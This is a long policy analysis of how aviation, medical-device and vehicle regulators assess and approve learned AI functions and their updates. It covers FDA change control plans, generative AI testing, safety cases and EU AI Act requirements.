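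| Highest software level at first | Starts with low levels such as D | C | C |
| Learning while in service | Later, if at all | Not in safety-related systems | Excluded |
| Main emphasis | How the finished model performs | The learning process, explanations and human oversight | The development process |

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's warning that adaptation may degrade performance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's approach as "bottom-up", meaning that companies bring real applications, starting with low-risk ones, and the agency uses an issue paper to work out what evidence each one needs.

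EASA began with principles centred on learning assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in how a model learned, so that the model meets its requirements and can handle inputs that were not in its training data. Developers must show that their data represent the conditions in which the system will fly. They must also quantify how well the model generalises. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI by its relation to people, from information tools through assistance and cooperation to advanced automation with little or no human intervention.

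EASA published its first proposed specifications on 10 November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular fields of aviation. On 3 June 2026, as an interim measure, EASA (2026) extended its draft technical guidance to advanced automation and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The proposed rules are more cautious than the guidance. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA's explanation that the rules deliberately limit how critical an AI system can be at first.

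The standards committee's document (ED-324 in Europe, ARP6983 in the United States) matters because regulators in both places could accept it, as they do DO-178C. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first issue to models that learn from labelled examples before entering service, and reinforcement learning would come in the second. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, gives a target of 31 December 2026.

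Agreement on the text may not be enough. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The agency wants companies to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and the range of inputs its data cover, and then to show that the installed system meets them. The objection is sensible, because although a careful process makes a good model more likely, a well-documented one could still have produced the invented image reader with a weakness on one type of machine.

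### Has any learned function been certified?

The clearest progress is at level D, the lowest useful level. Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, replacing a calculation that needs more computing power. Collins and the FAA agreed in an approved issue paper on how the company could show that the network complies. They treated it as level D because it only makes suggestions and a pilot always decides. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as proof that such functions can be certified under existing processes. However, an issue paper only settles the method and does not approve a product.

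The Swiss company Daedalean has a more ambitious project, a network that looks for other aircraft in camera images. The company's roadmap lists an application for a supplemental type certificate in December 2021 and a plan to reach level C in 2023. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that certification was expected in early 2025. In mid-2025 a Daedalean executive told the journalist Alex Scerri that the company had developed a method with both regulators, but still described certification as work to be done. EASA expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

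None of these projects is publicly known to have produced a certified learned function on a civil aircraft. An approval may have gone largely unnoticed, since issue papers are not generally public, but there can have been very few. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report published by the Transportation Department's library in June 2026, still refers to uncertainty over how to certify such systems with confidence. The gap for learned behaviour is therefore a future problem in aviation, unlike in medical devices, where hospitals already use learned products.

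The MAX suggests that the gap could open where a rating depends on assumptions about pilots, as Boeing's rating of MCAS did. Learned functions will probably arrive through supplemental or amended certificates, as additions to aircraft that already fly, and companies will keep the first ones at low assurance levels by making them advisory. Those levels then depend on the pilot noticing bad advice. That is a reasonable assumption for a cruising altitude, which a pilot can check against a chart. It is weaker for a traffic detector, because a pilot who has come to trust it may look out of the window less often, and an aircraft it misses produces no warning to question.

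Inheritance could also cause trouble later. Suppose the FAA certifies a traffic detector, and the aircraft's maker then fits a windscreen with a new coating that slightly alters the colours in the camera's images. An engineer who thinks of affected areas in terms of wires and structure might leave the detector out of the assessment because nobody has touched it. But anything that changes a network's inputs can change its behaviour. The committee's proposals for reviewing affected areas would help only if companies count a model's training data among the things a change can affect.

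## When an updated version counts as the same product

Makers of AI products also change the model itself, sometimes many times after approval. Each time, somebody has to decide whether the updated version is still the product that a regulator approved or the maker certified. They usually compare it with an earlier version, which then serves as a predicate.

Retraining makes this comparison difficult because it may change every weight in a model while leaving its intended use, architecture, and types of input and output unchanged. The law firm King & Spalding, in *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), quotes an FDA definition of continual learning under which the same input may give a different output after a change.

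Suppose two versions of a detector each find 900 of the same 1,000 cases of a disease. The new version could still miss 60 cases that the old one found, and find 60 that the old one missed. The specification sheet and the average detection rate would stay the same, but a doctor who had learned which kinds of cases the old version tended to miss would now double-check many of the wrong ones.

### When a changed device needs a new 510(k)

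Under 21 CFR 807.81, a maker needs a new 510(k) for a major change in a cleared device's intended use, or for a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, such as a significant change in design, material, chemical composition, energy source or manufacturing process. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval (PMA), whose makers generally have to apply to the FDA for any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

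The maker first judges whether a change is significant. If it decides the change isn't, it documents the change in its own records and can release the new version without asking the FDA.

The regulation's examples fit physical devices such as leg braces better than trained models. One company might add 5% more scans to its training data, get the same average accuracy and call the change insignificant. Another might reason that any retraining could alter which patients the software fails. The word "could" in the regulation supports the second company's reading, but the first company's is not obviously wrong.

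A new 510(k) is a slow way to clear a software update. Almarie and colleagues found that the median review of a 510(k) for an AI device took 151 days in 2024, so a company that submitted two updates a year would typically have one under review for about ten months of the year. The company could avoid this by never changing the model, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on European law, points out that a fixed model gradually loses accuracy.

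### What a predetermined change control plan contains

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a device's maker describe future changes in its original submission. The FDA reviews those changes along with the device, and the maker can then make them without a new submission.

The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The agency set out the details for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued the guidance in August 2025. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the reissued version also explains when a change still requires a new submission. A plan has three parts:

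1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The FDA wants only a few, each specific enough to test. A maker might plan to retrain the model on more data, support new makes of scanner, or improve results for a group of patients who were scarce in the original data.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the acceptance limits in advance.
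3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change might affect another, and the effect of making them all.

In the protocol, the FDA asks makers to keep test data separate from training data and to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. If a version doesn't meet its limits and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker has to record it and withhold the change.

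A maker also has to follow the methods in its plan. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to determine the correct answers by a different method from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. If a company releases a significant change that departs from its plan, the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

### Retraining a detector for a new scanner

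Suppose the FDA has cleared a detector that finds 90% of cases on one type of scanner and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. The maker's plan allows it to retrain the model for a second type. For each attempt, the maker must use new test scans from 400 patients with the disease on each scanner, and from healthy patients too. The plan sets two limits:

- On each scanner separately, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of cases found must be at least 85%.
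- The detector must not flag significantly more healthy patients than the original did.

All three of the maker's attempts meet the second limit. The table gives the share of cases found, with the lower end of the confidence interval in brackets.

| Attempt | Old scanner | New scanner | Both together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% (88%) | 80% (76%) | 85.5% (83%) | Stopped |
| 2 | 86% (83%) | 91% (88%) | 88.5% (86%) | Stopped |
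| 3 | 90% (87%) | 89% (86%) | 89.5% (87%) | Released |

In the first attempt, the model has not learned enough about the new scanner. The maker adds many more scans from that scanner to the training data, and the second model does well on it but gets worse on the old scanner, which hospitals already use. The third attempt balances performance on the two scanners.

The second attempt shows why the wording of the limits matters. If the plan had set a single limit for all patients, the lower end would have been 86% and the maker could have released the model. Hospitals with the old scanner would then have received an update that found fewer cases, under a plan that the FDA had reviewed. The FDA's guidance gives a similar hypothetical example, in which software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes has to perform equally well on new X-ray machines before its maker can add them.

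Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, was authorised through De Novo with a plan for updates. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a version retrained under that plan. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall accuracy as the original. The developers kept any one patient's data from appearing in both the training and test sets, and checked that the new version was no worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients.

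### Which version a later device has to match

Under the U.S. Code, the FDA may not use a version changed under a plan as a predicate. A later device has to match the version that the FDA cleared or approved before those changes. This rule largely prevents plans from speeding up the drift that builds up along a chain of cleared devices.

In the earlier example of drift, the share of cases found fell from 90% to 80% over five generations of readers. With five updates under a plan that keeps each one within 2 percentage points of the original, the share could not fall below 88%. A competitor that names the product as its predicate must also compare its device with the 90% version, even if no hospital still uses that version.

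The law also bars the FDA from clearing a plan unless the changed device would remain substantially equivalent to its own predicate. If a device already finds 2 percentage points fewer cases than its predicate, the FDA should therefore reject a plan that would let it lose another 2.

These rules do not prevent drift from one clearance to the next. According to the FDA's 2024 guidance, once the maker gets the updated version cleared in a new 510(k), that version can become a predicate. The agency doesn't intend to re-review whether changes made under the plan were adequate, though it will want to know how the device now performs. The next device could then find 86% and be compared with the version that found 88%. A plan shouldn't make the drift faster, because the starting point moves only when the FDA clears a device, not with every update.

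### Few makers use the plans

Almarie and colleagues found a plan in the public summaries of only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). Plans were less common in radiology, where 15 of 125 devices had one (12%), than in other specialties, where 13 of 43 did (30%). American companies had plans for 17 of their 71 devices (24%), and foreign companies for 11 of their 97 (11%). The researchers suggest that many makers are unsure how to put the FDA's expectations into practice.

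The newer figures are no higher. Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* counts 30 plans among 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 (10%). The two counts may have used different methods, so the fall in the share is uncertain, but there is no sign of rapid growth. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues studied devices from 2023 to 2025 and called the low use a "missed opportunity".

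For the devices without a plan, the counts don't show whether makers leave the models unchanged, submit a new 510(k) for each update, or decide themselves that their updates are not significant. The difference matters because an unchanged model may slowly become less accurate, while a model that its maker retrains without telling the FDA may change in ways no reviewer has considered.

### Updates to cars and aircraft

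A carmaker certifies a vehicle as it was when it was built. If the company later sends the car new software over the air, it doesn't have to certify the car again or ask NHTSA first. But the Safety Act prohibits manufacturers from knowingly disabling equipment installed to meet a federal standard, so an update that switched off stability control, for example, would be illegal.

An update that made a self-driving car drive worse would not violate any federal standard, because none yet covers how a car drives itself. Such a software update introduced Waymo's school bus fault.

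A recall can itself be a software update, and NHTSA doesn't have to test or approve it before the company sends it to the cars. The agency can investigate afterwards, as it did with Tesla's Autopilot and Waymo's school bus fault, and can require a better remedy if the update is inadequate.

This order makes sense because if a fleet's software drives cars into flooded roads, every week spent reviewing the fix keeps the faulty version in use for another week. The company could take the cars off the road in the meantime, but that is harder when private owners depend on them.

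The remedy may introduce a new fault. Suppose engineers retrain a model to recognise school buses more reliably, and it also starts braking for large yellow lorries on fast roads. The recall report would describe the school bus problem and its fix. If the company didn't find the new fault in its own tests, NHTSA would probably learn of it from crashes or complaints.

In aviation, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. A company can make a minor change by a method the FAA has accepted, without first sending the agency its data, but a major change needs the FAA's approval and is subject to the changed product rule. Retraining a network that advises pilots would probably be a major change if it noticeably altered the advice.

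### How much an advance plan can settle

An advance plan is better than the alternatives available to most makers. The company sets its limits before it has results to defend, must compare each update with the original, and can improve the model without waiting months for a review. Harrison.ai's petition for exemption from review would have let makers decide how much monitoring their devices needed and, according to Carey, gave the FDA no way to evaluate each maker's plan. With a PCCP, the agency can evaluate the plan before the device goes on sale.

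But a plan only covers changes the maker foresaw. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. In another of the FDA's hypothetical cases, software that checks for feeding tubes can't add a search for collapsed lungs under a plan that doesn't mention it. Including the new search in the plan often wouldn't help, because the FDA thinks it can seldom judge a new medical use in advance. So a plan wouldn't give Harrison.ai an easy way to add the many findings it wants to offer.

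International regulators have taken a similar position. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published its own document on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in August. Under the document, the plans must stay within a product's original intended use, and a maker who revises a plan will usually need a new authorisation.

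Planned retraining can also have unplanned effects. The FDA gives the hypothetical case of a company that retrains hospital alarm software that detects when a patient becomes unstable. The new model performs as well as the old one, but the company notices that it can now also predict instability before it starts. The company needs a new submission to advertise this ability. This change is welcome, but retraining could also produce an unwelcome one that the planned tests were not designed to find.

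The value of a plan therefore depends on its test data. In the scanner example, the third model passed on both machines. But if all the test scans came from outpatient clinics, they would be weak evidence of how the model performs in emergency departments, where patients are more likely to move during a scan. The FDA asks makers how they will keep their test data representative as patients and equipment change, and which high-risk subgroups they will test, but a maker can answer both questions sensibly and still leave out an important group of patients.

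Repeated attempts weaken a test too. A model that truly finds 85% of cases has about a 2.5% chance of passing the example's limit on one scanner by luck. If the maker tried 20 such models, each on new test scans, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed. If the maker reuses the same scans instead, the developers gradually learn what the test contains. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this, and the plan should also limit the number of attempts.

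Continuous learning, in which a model keeps updating itself while in use, is a harder case. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but it expects the maker to test the whole device after each change. King & Spalding see this as a significant barrier, since a model that changes daily would need daily testing, probably by other software. The requirement is reasonable, because without these tests a hospital would be relying on a version that nobody had checked.

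Even when a maker tests properly, few people outside the company see the results. Under a plan, the maker keeps the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA in its own files. The agency can examine those files during an inspection. It recommends that makers tell users how an update performs, and it asks whether users will be able to read the new labelling before installing an update, whether they can decline the update, and whether the maker can restore the previous version. A hospital with those options could run both versions on its own past scans before switching.

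## Ways to assess the learned behaviour itself

A regulator that doesn't want to rely on a product's resemblance to an older one needs evidence of how the new product itself behaves. Governments are considering three main ways to get it: an examination loosely modelled on those doctors take, a written safety argument for each system, and AI requirements added to product law. They could also keep the comparison but make it stricter. All of these options would mean more work for makers than comparison does now.

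### What comparison saves

Almarie and colleagues found that the median 510(k) review of an AI device took 151 days in 2024 and the median De Novo review took 372, a difference of more than seven months. But the 510(k) group had 159 devices and the De Novo group only nine. The FDA also has to write a new regulation for each De Novo device, and the 510(k) group included 20 "special" submissions, a shorter form that makers mostly use when they change their own devices. An ordinary image reader would probably take longer to review under De Novo, but perhaps not seven months longer.

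A De Novo request would also cost the maker more than a 510(k). By law, the FDA's standard fee is 30% of the premarket approval fee for a De Novo request and 4.5% for a 510(k). Almarie and colleagues think short reviews and lower evidence requirements probably attract makers to the 510(k) pathway.

Comparison also makes it easier to predict what the FDA will want. Before paying for a study, a company can read its chosen predicate's public summary and the special controls for that type of device. This helps small firms most, because one badly chosen study can use up their money.

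The strongest argument for speed is that patients may benefit sooner. Suppose new software would help hospitals find 30 extra cases of a disease every month. A seven-month delay would mean 210 cases found late or not at all. If the longer review led to the fixing of a weakness that would have caused the software to miss five cases a month, the fix would take three and a half years to make up for the delay.

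Delaying approval doesn't harm patients if the software doesn't help doctors, as seems to have been true of mammography software in ordinary practice. Regulators seldom know in advance whether a product will help, because so few AI devices have public evidence of benefit to patients. Delay can also cause harm with cars. Waymo's vehicles very probably injure fewer people than human drivers do, so a driving test that kept them off the road for a year would have led to more injuries.

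### An examination for generative AI

The FDA's most detailed thinking about testing behaviour directly is in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper the agency published in August 2026. It concerns generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose a policy change.

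An image reader takes a scan and marks it, so a company can test it on a representative sample of scans. But a patient can type anything into a medical chatbot, and its reply may depend on everything said earlier. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA thinks the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing to be practical.

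The FDA would first rate a function's risk on two scales. One is how independently the software acts, from giving general information, through recommending an action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives several of the agency's examples:

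| What the software does | Lower consequence | Higher consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A company could not lower its rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation. Reviewers would also look at whole conversations, since a chat that starts with general information can drift into telling a patient what to do. They would count unnecessary emergency department visits as harm, so a chatbot could not pass by sending everyone to emergency.

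The FDA would then assess the software's competence, starting with benchmarks, which are large standard tests that don't involve patients. The paper proposes ten elements in four groups, and the company would use those relevant to its device. For a chatbot that advises people with diabetes on insulin, testers might check the following:

| Group | Elements | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 3 | Does it send someone with signs of dangerously low blood sugar for urgent help? |
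| Clinical proficiency | 4 | Does it question a blood sugar reading that can't be right? |
| Generalisability | 2 | Does it give the same advice when the patient words the question differently? |
| Conduct as an agent | 1 | Does it wait for a person's approval before a step it can't undo? |

Benchmarks can't show how real patients and doctors will use a device, so the second stage is clinical confirmation. A company might run the software on past patients' records, run it silently alongside normal care, have actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge its handling of real cases. The FDA would not require every device to undergo the most demanding option, a study that follows patients forward in time.

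Two features of this plan would address weaknesses of approval by comparison. The FDA would judge the finished product as patients will use it, rather than the general-purpose model inside it. And where a question has no single correct answer, the standard could be a panel of qualified clinicians or a typical practising clinician. That standard does not become slightly weaker with each new product, as one based on a chain of predicates can.

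The cost would depend largely on who marks the answers. The FDA wants markers to be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model, and it would apply the same rule to a language model used as a marker. Automatic marking would make large tests much cheaper, but somebody would have to check the automatic marker against human experts. Public tests also become less reliable over time, because a model's training data may include the questions.

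### What the FDA's paper leaves open

The paper does not settle whether the FDA already has the legal power to do all this. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks the ideas for testing before sale seem to fit existing processes, while those for monitoring afterwards may need new powers.

It is also unclear what would happen to substantial equivalence. Neither scale measures how closely a device resembles an earlier one, so a company could not tell from a high score alone whether it could still use a predicate. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not explained how the scales relate to classes I to III. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, wants the agency to keep the scales and classes separate. The risk rating would guide how much evidence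 a maker supplies, while existing law would still determine the device's class, whether a predicate is available and which route applies. If the FDA agreed, a generative device could take the new examination and still go through 510(k).

According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared software from UpDoc through 510(k) in December 2025. A language model talks with the patient, while a fixed protocol makes the decisions. But a spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. The two accounts probably differ over what counts as a generative AI device. A reviewer can compare a protocol like UpDoc's with an older rule-based product, but the comparison won't show whether the language model misunderstands what a patient tells it.

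Much of the argument since August has been about the FDA's question of whether to accept more uncertainty before sale if makers monitor their devices more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review and so has an interest in the answer, strongly supports the idea because a study before sale captures one version at one moment. Lenz observes that the agency has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the attention to monitoring because she finds current standards too loose. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but in her experience they don't always do it.

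Monitoring could find faults that recall records miss if clinicians review a sample of ordinary outputs instead of waiting for complaints. If a chatbot makes a serious mistake in one conversation in 500, reviewers would have to read about 1,500 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They would need to read many more to learn whether the mistakes cluster in one group of patients. Monitoring also finds faults only after patients have been exposed to them, so relying on it makes more sense for advice about poison ivy than for advice about chest pain.

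Other comments concern the standard for passing. Lenz notes that the paper doesn't explain how a company should set its acceptance criteria, and thinks it should have addressed this first. The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks to claims of general "competency", which could suggest that software has a doctor's all-round judgement. It also fears that sharp cutoffs on the risk scales would lead companies to design products around the cutoffs. These objections are fair, and the FDA could meet them by publishing worked examples with pass marks.

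All of this will take time. According to Covington, the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance documents years later. The changes would also make little difference to the products hospitals already use, most of which are image readers rather than generative AI. The examination's element on subgroups lists features of people, such as accent and literacy, so applying it unchanged to the invented image reader could miss that product's weakness on one type of scanner.

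### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. The maker breaks a main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Unlike a standard with a fixed test, a safety case lets the maker choose the evidence, but the maker has to explain why it is enough.

Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars do not create unreasonable risk around school buses, on city roads with limits up to 45 mph. At that speed a car covers 20 metres a second. If its software needs one second to react and the car then brakes fairly gently, it stops in about 70 metres. So the software has to recognise the bus from at least that far away. The argument might continue like this:

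| Claim | Evidence | A gap that a reviewer might find |
|---|---|---|
| The software recognises a stopped bus from 70 metres | Track tests and recorded drives | Every test bus was in full view |
| The car stays stopped until the lights go off and the stop arm folds away | Staged stops and simulation | No test lasted longer than 20 seconds |
| If the software is unsure, it treats the vehicle as a school bus | Tests with unusual buses | The software can be both sure and wrong |
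| Each new version passes the same tests before release | Release records | An update adds behaviour that the old tests don't cover |

Many readers would think the argument complete without the second row, but that row covers what went wrong with Waymo's software in 2025. The fourth row matters because an update introduced that fault. A reviewer reading this table can ask about both points, which a brake test can't check.

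The method suits learned behaviour because it doesn't require anyone to read the rules inside a neural network. The company shows what the network does in the relevant conditions and what protects people when it fails. Because nobody inspects the rules, the evidence can never cover every case, so the company must also explain why the untested cases are acceptable.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the maker writes it and has an incentive to find it convincing. Boeing, for example, had a simulator test to support its claim that pilots would correct an MCAS error within seconds, but the test was incomplete. A safety case would have let a reviewer challenge that claim, but only if the reviewer had enough time and expertise and could see the company's unfavourable results.

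### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

In January 2026 Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would require safety cases for automated driving systems. It would be the first federal statute on the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley Austin's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Latta introduced the bill in February.

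Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would bar companies from selling an automated driving system, or a vehicle equipped with one, without a safety case showing that it "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". The case would have to describe the system's hardware and software, the conditions it is designed for, the company's hazard analysis, and the criteria it used to judge performance. It would also have to explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, including responding properly to pedestrians, wheelchair users, school buses and emergency personnel, obeying traffic law, and recognising when conditions fall outside the system's limits.

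That list covers several of the faults that have led to recalls. But the bill would not require NHTSA to read or approve the argument before the cars go on sale; a company would hand it over only if the agency asked. Companies would still certify their own cars, but they would now be certifying something about driving. This would help NHTSA investigate, since it could demand the argument at the start and see which claim had failed. The effect before sale would depend on how carefully companies examined their own work.

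The bill would require a safety case for each version of the software, which is directly relevant to faults introduced by updates. Its definitions don't specify how large a change must be to count as a new version. The January draft, published by the U.S. House of Representatives as the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, also listed optional contents for the safety case, including how the company checks updates before release, can reverse them, and monitors cars in use. The bill as introduced omits this list.

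Other provisions would increase some kinds of scrutiny and reduce others. Companies would report their mileage every quarter for five years, which would let outsiders calculate crash rates. But they would have at least 30 days to report a serious crash, whereas they now have five days after learning of it. States could not ban the sale of a system whose maker has developed the required safety case, and could not demand their own crash reports. Federal standards could no longer require manual controls in vehicles built only for automated driving. If NHTSA rarely asked for the safety cases, the bill could remove more scrutiny than it added.

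Congress has not passed the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026. A House subcommittee sent the bill to the full committee on 10 February by 12 votes to 11 (The Lobby News, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). An industry group that includes Waymo supported it and unions opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). By June the parties on the full committee still had not reached an agreement, according to Peters, Fischer and Little's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026).

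Driverless trucks have had more success. On 22 May a different House committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill. It would give the Transportation Department two years to write a standard requiring makers to show, in a safety case, that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Peters and colleagues add that vehicles carrying hazardous materials or mainly children would still need a person on board.

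That bill was not law by mid-November either, and campaigners want Congress to abandon it, partly because they think it clears the way for untested vehicles. Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that after the Democrats won the House in the midterm elections, Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, said he would not start from scratch. Members will have to reintroduce the bill if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027. Meanwhile, NHTSA can keep working on a driving standard under its existing powers.

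### UN rules and approval before sale

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulations for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. There are two because countries belong to different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. The Global Technical Regulation is also meant for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The rules were expected to enter into force about a month after adoption, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

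Both rely on a safety case. The maker must run an audited safety management system, test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring and reporting after sale. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and the vehicle must record data that investigators can use.

European type approval differs from the SELF DRIVE Act mainly in who reads the argument and when, because an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that authorities would evaluate the maker's evidence, including its simulations, and could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. An examiner could ask about the missing row in the school bus argument before the cars carried passengers.

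The rules contain few numbers. One draft requirement is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". A co-chair of the group that wrote the rules said they depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach lets the rules cover very different vehicles, but two authorities could reach different decisions from the same evidence. It also makes the rules hard to copy into American standards, which by law must be objective. Sidley Austin thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text, though it may influence what American regulators regard as good evidence.

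Governments bear part of the cost because they need examiners who understand machine learning and simulation. The system is also untried. The FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology" in its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

### AI requirements in product law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for AI to those in existing product laws. If a medical device contains AI and already needs assessment by an independent body, the Act generally classes the AI as high-risk. The maker must then manage risks throughout the product's life, keep records, provide for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. Training and test data must be sufficiently representative and reflect the setting where people will use the system.

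The data requirement would apply to the invented image reader whatever product it resembled. An assessor could ask which scanners the hospitals use and whether the data include images from them. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy, so the result would still depend on the assessor's questions and on technical standards that were late.

The Act applies indirectly to cars and aircraft. Lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write new rules under the vehicle and aviation laws, as EASA is doing with its AI specifications. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed treating medical devices in a similar way, to spare makers two overlapping sets of rules.

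The Act's requirements for AI in regulated products were due to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has since become law. For now the Act offers little evidence about whether such requirements catch faults that product law misses.

### Making the comparison stricter

A regulator could instead keep 510(k) but change its terms, for example by letting a clearance lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. The FDA could clear the invented image reader for three years, on condition that the maker reports results from ordinary use, separated by scanner. Those results would reveal the reader's weakness on the second scanner.

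The maker would have to establish who really had the disease, which can require biopsies or a year of follow-up, and a small company might give up a useful product because it couldn't afford the study. The FDA would also need to decide whether unconfirmed devices could serve as predicates. Makers tend to choose recent predicates, so under a three-year limit many devices would be cleared by comparison with products that nobody had yet confirmed. Barring unconfirmed predicates would prevent this but push makers towards older ones.

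Staged evidence is a related idea, in which a product reaches a few users first and more as results come in. An FDA pilot called TEMPO already lets companies offer products without authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent. Starting small limits the harm from a hidden fault, as NHTSA's cap on Zoox's fleet does, but a small group of users may not include the people for whom the product fails.

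Some researchers would go further and license medical AI as states license doctors. Eglovitch notes that the FDA's paper cites two recent studies that propose examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting in place of current device rules. Licensing would probably need new legislation. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

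The most modest change would be to write criteria for equivalence that suit learned products. The FDA could require a maker to:

- run the new device and its predicate on the same cases, and report which cases only one of them found
- meet the limit separately for each type of equipment and each important group of patients
- compare the new device with the first device in the chain as well as the latest
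- explain, when the predicate used written rules, what new ways of failing the training could have introduced.

The first three would have caught the weak image reader, the five-generation decline, or both. The FDA can already ask for some of this, but written criteria would make companies plan for it.

A company often can't run a competitor's product, since the competitor has no reason to lend it. The FDA could get round this by keeping a private set of test cases for each common type of device and running every submission on it. The agency would have to pay for the cases, replace them as scanners and patients change, and stop companies from learning their contents through repeated attempts.
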